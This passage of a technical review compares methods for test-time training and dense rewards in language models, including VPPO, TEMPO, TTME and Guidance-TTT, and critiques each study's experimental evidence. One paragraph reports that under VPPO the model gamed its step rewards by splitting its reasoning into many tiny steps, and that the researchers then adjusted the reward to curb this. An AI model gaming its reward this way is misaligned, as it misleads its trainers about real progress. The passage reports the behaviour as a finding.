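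This is fairly direct evidence that a dense signal can help at test time when every attempt fails, though the average saving is modest. The experiment doesn't measure whether SDPO keeps the model's solutions varied.

### A trial in which feedback gave no lift

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* tested SDPO on five tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, with the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b. In the version with feedback, the second prompt included the compiler's result, any error messages, the kernel's speed and, where available, a correct solution from the same batch. A prompt-only version left out the execution feedback. The scores are the share of kernels that were correct and faster than the reference code:

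| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| Prompt-only | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Results varied far more between seeds than between the two versions, but the prompt-only version was ahead every time.

The paper hypothesizes that a continuous reward makes the feedback redundant. If one correct kernel runs twice as fast as another, their scores already show which is better, and a written report of the same measurement adds little. But on a pass/fail question, the error messages may be the only way to tell one failure from another.

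The hypothesis is plausible, but this trial only weakly supports it. SDPO's token advantages replaced the reward in the update, so the speed scores weren't available to substitute for the feedback. There are also simpler explanations. The model had already trained on 80 similar tasks, after which 98.4% of its kernels were correct, so error messages were probably rare. Its answers filled a gap in a template and were typically about 7 to 15 tokens long, which left little room for token-level credit assignment to help.

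The prompt-only version may also have barely trained. Its second prompt was about six tokens longer than the first, so the two sets of probabilities were probably almost the same. With seed 42 it scored 38.8%, close to the model's 37.5% before adaptation. If so, the feedback did slight harm, and the comparison is weak evidence about continuous rewards. A better test would keep the reward in the update and run both versions on the same tasks, under a pass/fail reward and under a continuous one.

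### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

Failed reasoning often starts well, as Liu and colleagues found when they restarted failed attempts from just before the first error. In *Save the Good Prefix*, they base a training method on this finding, called Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). The model numbers its reasoning steps, and a process reward model scores each step of every failed attempt. VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first mistake.

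VPPO gives every token in a correct attempt a value of 1. In a failed attempt, it gives tokens before the first mistake 0.5 and the rest 0. It then averages the values within each attempt, averages those results over the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the tokens before the first mistake make up a quarter of each, the group average is 0.125. Those tokens then have an advantage of +0.375, and the rest have −0.125.

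VPPO's signal is not intrinsic, because it needs a verdict on the final answer and a second model that can recognise mistakes. On 1,700 failed solutions with known first errors, that second model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, found the exact step 63.2% of the time, placed the error too early 25.0% of the time and placed it too late 7.3% of the time. Late placements are the harmful ones, because VPPO then rewards wrong reasoning.

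Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for step rewards. They consider a problem with $H$ steps, two choices at each step and a single correct path, and a policy that starts by choosing at random. A complete attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, so with 20 steps the first success takes about a million attempts on average, and an outcome reward teaches nothing until then. With step rewards, half of the attempts get the first step right and earn credit for it immediately. Once the policy has learned that step, about half of its attempts get the second step right too, and so on. For a learning rate $\eta$, a step reward $\alpha$ and a permitted failure rate $\epsilon$, the expected numbers of attempts satisfy

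$$N_{\text{outcome}} \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{2^H}{\eta H}\right),\qquad N_{\text{step}} \le O\!\left(\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ and $O$ hide constant factors.

The exponential gap depends on the random start. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem in about one attempt in eight, which is often enough to learn from an outcome reward. The proof also assumes a perfect error detector. It allows only one correct path, so it can't show whether step rewards preserve several methods.

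Liu and colleagues tested VPPO in ordinary training on mathematics problems with known answers. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks and pass@128 over AIME 2024 and 2025:

| | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, VPPO | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 35.4 | 49.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 44.8 | 68.1 | 70.6 |

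The gains in pass@128 suggest that the models remained able to solve more problems, though for Qwen3-4B, pass@8 and pass@16 were slightly lower than with GRPO. Which steps get the credit seems to matter, since an earlier method that averages the step scores and adds them to the outcome reward did worse than GRPO on all three models.

The model also learned to exploit step rewards. At first, VPPO rewarded everything before the first mistake, so the model split its reasoning into many tiny steps, which put more text before the step with the error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the end of the correct stretch, over a length equal to the question's.

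### Step rewards learned from another model's solutions

If no process reward model exists for a task, a method can try to infer step rewards from good solutions. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain examples of skilled behaviour. The examples are four solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems.

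Training alternates between two models. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the tokens of Claude's solutions than to those of the policy's failed attempts. The policy then trains on these scores, usually combined with a larger outcome reward. When the policy solves a problem, its solution is added to Claude's as a good example. Adding these solutions made training more stable, but it means the reward model also learns from correctness checks.

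Wu and colleagues froze a trained reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems from the MATH data set, with no outcome reward. The result was comparable to training with verified answers. They evaluated the model on separate tests, so although they call this test-time training, it is closer to ordinary training with a reusable reward. In another run without an outcome reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved by 13.6% on MATH-500.

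They also trained a policy only on problems that Qwen3-4B-Base had failed to solve. With the outcome reward, accuracy barely changed for a long time, as expected when most groups contain no success. With the learned step rewards, it rose early and ended higher. These rewards are dense, but they come from a stronger model's work, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can recover from repeated failures on its own.

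The step rewards in rePIRL, a dense signal from outside the model, helped with hard problems but did not keep the policy's token choices more varied than an outcome reward alone did. Over two passes through the mathematics data, entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.11 with rePIRL and to 0.12 with the outcome reward. With a confidence reward, it ended much lower, at 0.028.

### Recalibrating a critic during test-time training

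A learned reward can become unreliable as the policy changes and starts to write text unlike anything the reward model has seen. *TEMPO* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the plateaus and loss of variety in earlier test-time training to this drift. Shafayat and colleagues had stabilised majority-vote training by freezing the labels. TEMPO instead keeps correcting its source of rewards against problems with known answers.

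It starts by training a policy and a critic on about 17,000 labelled mathematics problems. The critic estimates, at every token, the chance that the response will turn out correct. TEMPO then alternates between two steps:

1. The critic trains on labelled problems, where a checker can show whether its estimates were right.
2. The policy answers unlabelled test questions, and the critic's estimate at the end of each response serves as the reward.

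For a response of $T$ tokens, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$A_t = V(x,y_{1:T}) - V(x,y_{1:t})$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, a bad step lowers it to 0.2, and a later correction raises it to a final 0.7. As printed, the formula gives the bad step +0.5 and the correction zero, because it subtracts the estimate made after each token. The usual practice is to subtract the estimate made before the token, which gives the bad step +0.2 and the correction +0.5. Even then the bad step gets some credit, because the response ended well.

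Zhang and colleagues justify the alternation with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for problems with hidden quantities. Here, the hidden quantity is which responses to the test questions are correct. The procedure alternates between estimating this and using the estimate to improve the policy. In their view, TTRL and similar methods carry out only the policy improvement step.

On AIME 2024, TEMPO raised the accuracy of OLMO3-7B from 33.0% to 51.1% and that of Qwen3-14B from 42.3% to 65.8%. On AIME 2025, the gains were 10.7 and 7.5 points. TEMPO's accuracy was still rising after 350 steps, whereas TTRL's levelled off and then declined. TEMPO has an advantage in this comparison because it uses labelled data throughout. A fairer control started from an OLMO3 model that had finished training on the labelled problems. More training on the same problems brought almost no improvement,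 while 200 steps of TEMPO improved the model steadily.

Zhang and colleagues also report that TEMPO kept pass@k high while variety collapsed under the other methods. They measure pass@8, which can rise just because individual answers become more accurate, so it doesn't show how many different ways of solving a problem remained.

The critic's signal varies from token to token and doesn't require a correct attempt in the group, but it isn't intrinsic. TEMPO needs labelled problems similar enough to the test questions for the critic's estimates to carry over, though it doesn't need answers to the test questions. Assuming that such problems are available is reasonable for competition mathematics but much less certain for an open research problem.

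### Intrinsic terms in a correctness reward

ISPO (Intrinsic Signal Policy Optimization), the method in *Momentum for Reasoning*, gets its extra signals from the policy's own probabilities. The first measures how much the reasoning $T$ raises the probability of the final answer $A$ to the question $Q$, per token of the answer:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\big[\log p(A\mid Q,T)-\log p(A\mid Q)\big]$$

If the log-probability of a three-token answer is −0.3 with the reasoning and −3.3 without it, the value is 3.0 / 3 = 1.0. ISPO multiplies this value by a weight, then adds the result to the reward of a correct attempt or subtracts it from the reward of a wrong one.

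The second signal applies to the 5% to 10% of tokens where the model is uncertain and training has noticeably changed its probabilities. At these tokens, correct attempts get a higher reward when the model is more confident, while wrong attempts get a higher reward when it is less confident and an extra penalty when entropy falls below a threshold. This is meant to keep the model from growing more confident in its mistakes.

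Both measurements are intrinsic, but the rewards are not, because which behaviour ISPO rewards depends on whether the answer is judged correct. The signals, which the paper calls dense, are dense only in the weaker sense, because ISPO averages the second one over the chosen tokens and adds everything into one number per attempt.

The added terms separate attempts with equal outcomes. The first term varied within more than 95% of the groups in which the outcome reward gave no advantage. But when every attempt is wrong, the update favours the attempts whose reasoning had the least influence on the answer and whose key tokens were the most uncertain. Neither property shows which attempt came closest to a solution, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges even small differences in either one.

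The reported gains are large. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with ISPO on about 17,000 problems, averaged 46.4% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. The scores were 55.4% and 44.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 50.1% and 38.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. But the baseline scores came from other papers, so differences in training data and settings may account for part of the gap. The main results are for one answer per question, so they don't show whether ISPO preserves variety. They also come from ordinary training with known answers, so they are not evidence about test-time adaptation.

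## Comparison with search that leaves the weights unchanged

Each remedy described so far tries to improve the weight updates. A search can instead keep the model frozen and add what it finds to the prompt. This takes less compute and avoids the narrowing that training can cause, although the search can still narrow around the solutions in its prompts.

### Written notes in place of weight updates

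In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues modify TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, two systems that train a model during a search. They replace the training with notes that the model writes for its own later attempts, a method they call Test-Time Memory Evolution (TTME). They leave the archive, the choice of starting points and the evaluator unchanged.

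The model keeps two sets of notes and revises both after every second step. One, Guideline Memory, contains lessons about writing programs that work. The model reads a summary of recent successes and failures and proposes up to three lessons, each with a trigger, an explanation and an action. One lesson is that a NumPy function for random numbers doesn't accept a `dtype` argument, and it includes the correct way to convert the result. The memory holds up to 24 lessons, and a lesson expires after 20 steps unless the model proposes it again.

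Strategy Memory stores ideas that raised a score. When a new program beats the one it started from, the model compares the two and describes the change without naming any function or variable, so the note also fits other programs. It then merges notes about the same idea into one entry. Before the next attempts, the model picks a strategy for each starting point and writes a short instruction for applying it there. If several look equally promising, it prefers one it hasn't yet assigned in that step. Half of the 64 attempts from each starting point get this instruction, and all 64 get the guidelines.

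These notes can use information that TTT-Discover's update discards. If all 64 programs in a group crash, every advantage is zero, but the error messages can still lead to a new guideline. The preference for unassigned strategies also helps keep the search from narrowing. But an idea enters Strategy Memory only after it has improved a score, so the memory doesn't preserve ideas that need several rounds of work before they improve the score.

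### Nine comparisons with weight updates

TTME had the best score in every comparison:

| System and model | Problem | Frozen, no memory | Weight updates | Frozen, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Erdős (lower is better) | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| | First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
| | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |
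| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Erdős (lower) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| | First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| ThetaEvolve, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.947375 | 0.9469 | 0.948148 |
| | Third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.519277 | 1.4930 | 1.464224 |
| | Hadamard matrix (higher) | 0.571085 | 0.5764 | 0.579938 |

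In the TTT-Discover runs, TTME passed the trained model's final score within the first 25 of the 50 steps on all three problems. With the larger model, it also beat TTT-Discover's records on Erdős' problem and the first autocorrelation inequality.

The scores for weight updates come from the original papers, although Liu, Chen and colleagues evidently ran the trained version of TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B themselves, since they report its running time and how many of its programs were valid. Their own ThetaEvolve runs used one random seed, while the original study used three. The single seed matters for the second autocorrelation inequality, where even the frozen search without memory beat the trained model. *ThetaEvolve* had reported that training beat frozen search for two models on four problems. It also found that the model kept skills from training, since a frozen copy of the trained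 model searched the same problem faster than the original model and reached better scores. Part of this advantage carried over to other problems.

The savings in computation and time are clearer than the gains in score. With Qwen3-8B in TTT-Discover, replacing training with memory cut the number of arithmetic operations by 83% to 85%, even counting those used for the notes. Running time, excluding program evaluation, fell from about 12 hours to between 5 and 7. If all 25,600 attempts ran for the full 1,000 seconds allowed, evaluation would add about 7,100 hours of program time to either method, divided among the available machines.

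The effect of removing one memory depended on the problem. With gpt-oss-120b on Erdős' problem, either memory alone achieved nearly the whole improvement (0.380865 and 0.380864, against 0.380862 with both). On the first autocorrelation inequality, neither helped much alone (1.5056 and 1.5060), but together they reached 1.5027. The two memories may complement each other on that problem, or one run may have been lucky.

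### Adding weight updates to the memory

Liu, Chen and colleagues combined notes with training for Qwen3-8B on two problems, and the combination did worse than either method alone on both. It scored 0.9441 on the second autocorrelation inequality, slightly below even the frozen search without memory, and 0.380944 on Erdős' problem. Combining the methods should have helped if the model had learned different things from the notes and the training.

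In the combined runs, the model being trained also wrote the notes and chose the strategies. The evaluator scores only programs, so training may have made the model worse at writing notes. Having a frozen copy write them would test this. The combined runs are new, while the scores for training alone are the published ones, so a problem in the new runs' implementation of training could also explain the result. The result is a reason not to assume that the two methods' gains add up, but a single score for each setting isn't enough to establish that the methods conflict.

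Liu, Chen and colleagues didn't count families of solutions, so it is unclear whether TTME keeps a search more varied. But they measured how often the search continued from a program that combined an idea from its parent with one from another line of descent. On the second autocorrelation inequality, such programs made up 24.7% of the starting points with TTME and 18.6% with training. On the first inequality, the shares were 10.2% and 8.2%.

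### Three studies with the same small model

Three groups have tested Qwen3-8B on the same three problems with a nominal budget of 25,600 attempts. Feng and colleagues also ran SimpleTES, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and refines several lines of solutions in parallel.

| Method | Source of the scores | Erdős (lower) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) | Type of score |
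|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover | Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 | Single |
| TTT-Discover, rerun | Feng and colleagues | 0.380995 | 1.50546 | 0.9463 | Mean of 3 runs |
| CURIO | Feng and colleagues | 0.380932 | 1.50513 | 0.9481 | Mean of 3 runs |
| SimpleTES (frozen) | Feng and colleagues | 0.381006 | 1.50628 | 0.9458 | Mean of 3 runs |
| Independent samples (frozen) | Feng and colleagues | 0.381091 | 1.51032 | 0.9318 | Mean of 3 runs |
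| TTT-Discover's search (frozen) | Liu, Chen and colleagues | 0.380957 | 1.50524 | 0.9448 | Single |
| TTME (frozen) | Liu, Chen and colleagues | 0.380927 | 1.50433 | 0.9492 | Single |

TTME has the best number in each column, but nobody has compared it directly with CURIO. Its lead over CURIO comes from comparing single TTME scores with CURIO averages, so one good run could explain it. On Erdős' problem the lead is 0.000005, while the two TTT-Discover results differ by 0.000063, more than ten times as much. The leads on the autocorrelation inequalities are more convincing because they are larger than the differences between the two TTT-Discover results.

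The benefit of training is also hard to see at this size. The same search with frozen weights scores worse than the published TTT-Discover results on two problems and ties on the first autocorrelation inequality. It scores better than the rerun on two problems and worse on one. The open-source reproduction of TTT-Discover by Lee and colleagues, which trained the model, reached 0.380956 on Erdős' problem, almost the same as the frozen search's 0.380957.

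The fairest comparison of trained and frozen models in the table is between SimpleTES and the rerun of TTT-Discover, because the same group ran both three times. TTT-Discover, which trains the model, did slightly better on all three problems. But on the denoising task with the 8B model, SimpleTES did better on both held-out data sets, scoring 0.6958 against 0.6842 on one and 0.7118 against 0.6468 on the other.

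Training seems to help more with gpt-oss-120b, where the published TTT-Discover scores beat the frozen search without memory on all three problems by wider margins. Training also made the H100 kernel much faster. TTME has been tested only on mathematical constructions so far, so its results don't show whether written notes could replace training for kernels.

### Short adaptation on KernelBench

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* argues that weight updates can do harm when a search already has a detailed score. Its author, Jarrod Barnes, compared two ways of using 320 attempts on the same five KernelBench tasks and with the same gpt-oss-120b model as in the self-distillation trial. Best-of-N drew 64 independent kernels for each task. Test-time training drew 32 per task, made one GRPO update to an adapter shared by all five tasks, and repeated this for up to five updates in the main runs.

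Best-of-N counts a task as solved if any of its 64 kernels is correct and faster than the reference code. By that measure it solved all five tasks, and 18 of the 20 tasks in the full test set. The best checkpoint from test-time training scored 30.6%, averaged over three seeds, but that figure is the share of individual kernels that succeed, so the two results are not directly comparable. In the training run that Barnes reports step by step, the first 160 attempts, made before any update, already included a success on every task. Keeping the best kernel for each task from those attempts would also have solved all five, with half as many attempts as best-of-N.

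On the measure common to both methods, the share of successful kernels, best-of-N scored 39.8%, nine points above training. Training can't have caused even this gap by damaging the model. The procedure keeps the best checkpoint of each run and counts the untrained model as a checkpoint, so a run can't finish below its starting point. Measurements also appear to shift between runs. On a second set of five tasks, the same untrained model succeeded in 36.9% of attempts in the best-of-N run and in 17.5% at the start of the training run. Small timing errors might explain some of this difference if many kernels run at close to the reference speed.

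The budgets are equal only up to the first update, because Barnes draws 160 new attempts to measure each checkpoint. The second update brings the total to 480 attempts and the fifth to 960.

### Evidence for a loss of variety

Barnes attributes the poor results to "over-sharpening", in which updates concentrate the policy on mediocre kernels that happened to succeed early. In the detailed run, the share of successful kernels rose from 37.5% to 42.5% after two updates, fell to 36.3% after the third, and recovered to 41.3% after the fifth. The share changed much more on individual tasks. On one, it rose from 9.4% to 46.9% in two updates and then fell to 25.0%. When each task had its own run, four of the five runs peaked within the first two updates.

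A falling success rate doesn't by itself show narrowing, and the study doesn't count how many different kernels the model wrote. Its most direct test measures the surprisal of 320 fixed kernels under each checkpoint. The rank correlation between surprisal and speed went from −0.20 to −0.28 during training, which means that faster kernels tended to be less surprising and that this tendency grew stronger. These numbers suggest the opposite of Barnes's conclusion that the model grew more confident in its worst kernels.

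At a tenth of the default learning rate, a single update brought the share of successful kernels to 55.0%, higher than at any checkpoint in the default run, but further updates lowered it. At a still lower rate, training never improved on the starting model.

These experiments do not settle whether long training helps, as Barnes partly acknowledges. A TTT-Discover run makes 50 updates and 80 times as many attempts. The KernelBench runs also used plain GRPO without an archive. In TTT-Discover's tests, that combination barely beat independent sampling even after 50 updates.

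The low sampling temperature of 0.25 made it harder still to learn anything new. If the model chose its method in a single sampling step, a method ten times rarer than another at temperature 1 would be 10,000 times rarer at 0.25. Groups of 32 kernels would then seldom contain an unusual approach for the update to reinforce. Beating the reference code is also a different aim from setting a record. The starting model could often beat the reference already, whereas a record may require many rounds of improvement.

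### Choosing the least expected correct kernel

The same study proposes using surprise to choose among kernels, without training on it. After the evaluator removes the incorrect kernels, the method picks the one the model considered least probable. Barnes reasons that ordinary code is far more common in training data than expert code, so a model's confidence reflects how common an approach is and is a poor indicator of its speed.

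Over five tasks with two seeds each, the least expected correct kernel beat the reference code in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the most expected one and 59% for a random correct one. Timing the three least expected kernels and keeping the fastest succeeded every time. The gap between 80% and 50% comes from only three cases, in which the least expected kernel beat the reference and the most expected one did not. If the two rules were equally good, all three cases would favour the least expected kernel one time in eight.

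In a test on more tasks, surprise beat confidence on nine of nineteen. It did so on six of the eight tasks where the kernels' probabilities varied widely, but on only three of the eleven where the model wrote nearly the same kernel each time. The rule can also save only the work of timing kernels, because it still requires checking all of them for correctness. If timing is quick, one can time every correct kernel and keep the fastest.

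### Training a small model to advise a large one

Guidance-TTT, the method in *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), freezes the large model that writes the solutions and trains only a small model that guides it. The small model, usually Qwen3-8B, reads a summary of an archived solution and suggests a change in natural language. The large model, GLM-5.2, then rewrites the program accordingly. Guidance-TTT trains the small model on the evaluator's scores, using TTT-Discover's adaptive objective. It makes 30 updates with 128 attempts each, or 3,840 attempts in total.

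They tested the parts on a puzzle about packing irregular pieces, scored from 0 to 100, and on the H100 kernel problem:

| | Packing (higher is better) | Kernel, microseconds (lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 8B adviser, frozen GLM-5.2 | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen 8B adviser, frozen GLM-5.2 | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Trained 8B solver, no large model | 41.63 | 9,665 |

Jiang and colleagues take the bottom row as evidence that training works better on strategy than on whole solutions. But the 8B solver had to write all the code itself, while the advisers had a much stronger model write it, so most of the gap in that row probably reflects programming ability. The top two rows better isolate the effect of training, which added seven points on packing and made the kernel 2.5% faster.

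Each figure comes from one search, and other changes affected the packing score just as much. Showing the adviser a second archived solution lowered the packing score to 82.12, and replacing GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lowered it to 85.32. A larger, 14-billion-parameter adviser scored 89.80 on packing but improved the kernel to 1,129 microseconds. K-Search, which uses two frozen commercial models, had already reached 1,131 microseconds.

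A strong frozen programmer seems to prevent equal-reward groups. None of the 240 groups in either of the two searches consisted entirely of failures. Proposals can still get the wrong credit. In one group, two proposals specified the same packing mechanism, but the one whose program failed to compile got a negative advantage and the one whose program ran got a positive advantage.

The searches still narrowed to descendants of a single solution, which can stall progress without ending it. In the last three packing updates, every starting point descended from one solution found at update 20. The model produced 341 valid programs, 17 of which improved on their parents, but none beat the best solution so far. The kernel search ended the same way. On a third task, speeding up a statistical method, all starting points shared one ancestor for seven updates without a new record, but the search then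 improved again.

*HarnessTTT* (2026) divides the work similarly. It trains a model to design the search procedure, or harness, that a frozen 9B model follows. It reached 0.380919 on Erdős' problem, better than any of the 8B results above, though with a different model and kind of search. The harnesses also worked with stronger frozen models, whereas the weights from ordinary test-time training fit only the model that produced them.

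### Cost per problem and equal budgets

On the packing puzzle, Jiang and colleagues measured a cost of $283 for TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b and about $120 for Guidance-TTT with the same model frozen. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had estimated $500 for TTT-Discover. The scores were close, at 83.72 for TTT-Discover and 83.19 for Guidance-TTT. Guidance-TTT cost less only because it made 3,840 attempts, compared with 25,600 for TTT-Discover. Each of its attempts cost more, at about 3.1 cents compared with 1.1 cents. The comparison doesn't show what TTT-Discover had found by its 3,840th attempt.

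Feng and colleagues warn that equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal tokens, running time or training compute. TTME makes calls to write notes and choose strategies in addition to its 25,600 attempts, but it still uses far less computation than training. One training run with Qwen3-8B takes as many operations as about six TTME runs. A comparison at equal computation would therefore let the frozen search run six times and keep the best result, but that would also require six times as many evaluations. Which budget matters depends on the problem, because evaluation takes little computation for a short matrix calculation and a lot for an experiment that trains another model.

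Elaborate search methods that leave the weights frozen also need to be compared with simple ones. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple methods against systems that evolve programs. One drew independent samples, and the other repeatedly generated a batch of programs and showed the model some that had run successfully. In every setting, at least one of them matched or beat the evolutionary system on an equal budget. How the researchers had defined the space of possible solutions mattered more than which search method they used.

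A fair test of weight updates would give every method the same model, problem description, starting solutions, evaluator and tuning effort. It would repeat each search several times and report the best score both at equal numbers of evaluations and at equal total compute, since the methods could rank differently on the two measures. It would also count the solution families found with updated weights and with frozen weights, which none of these studies did.
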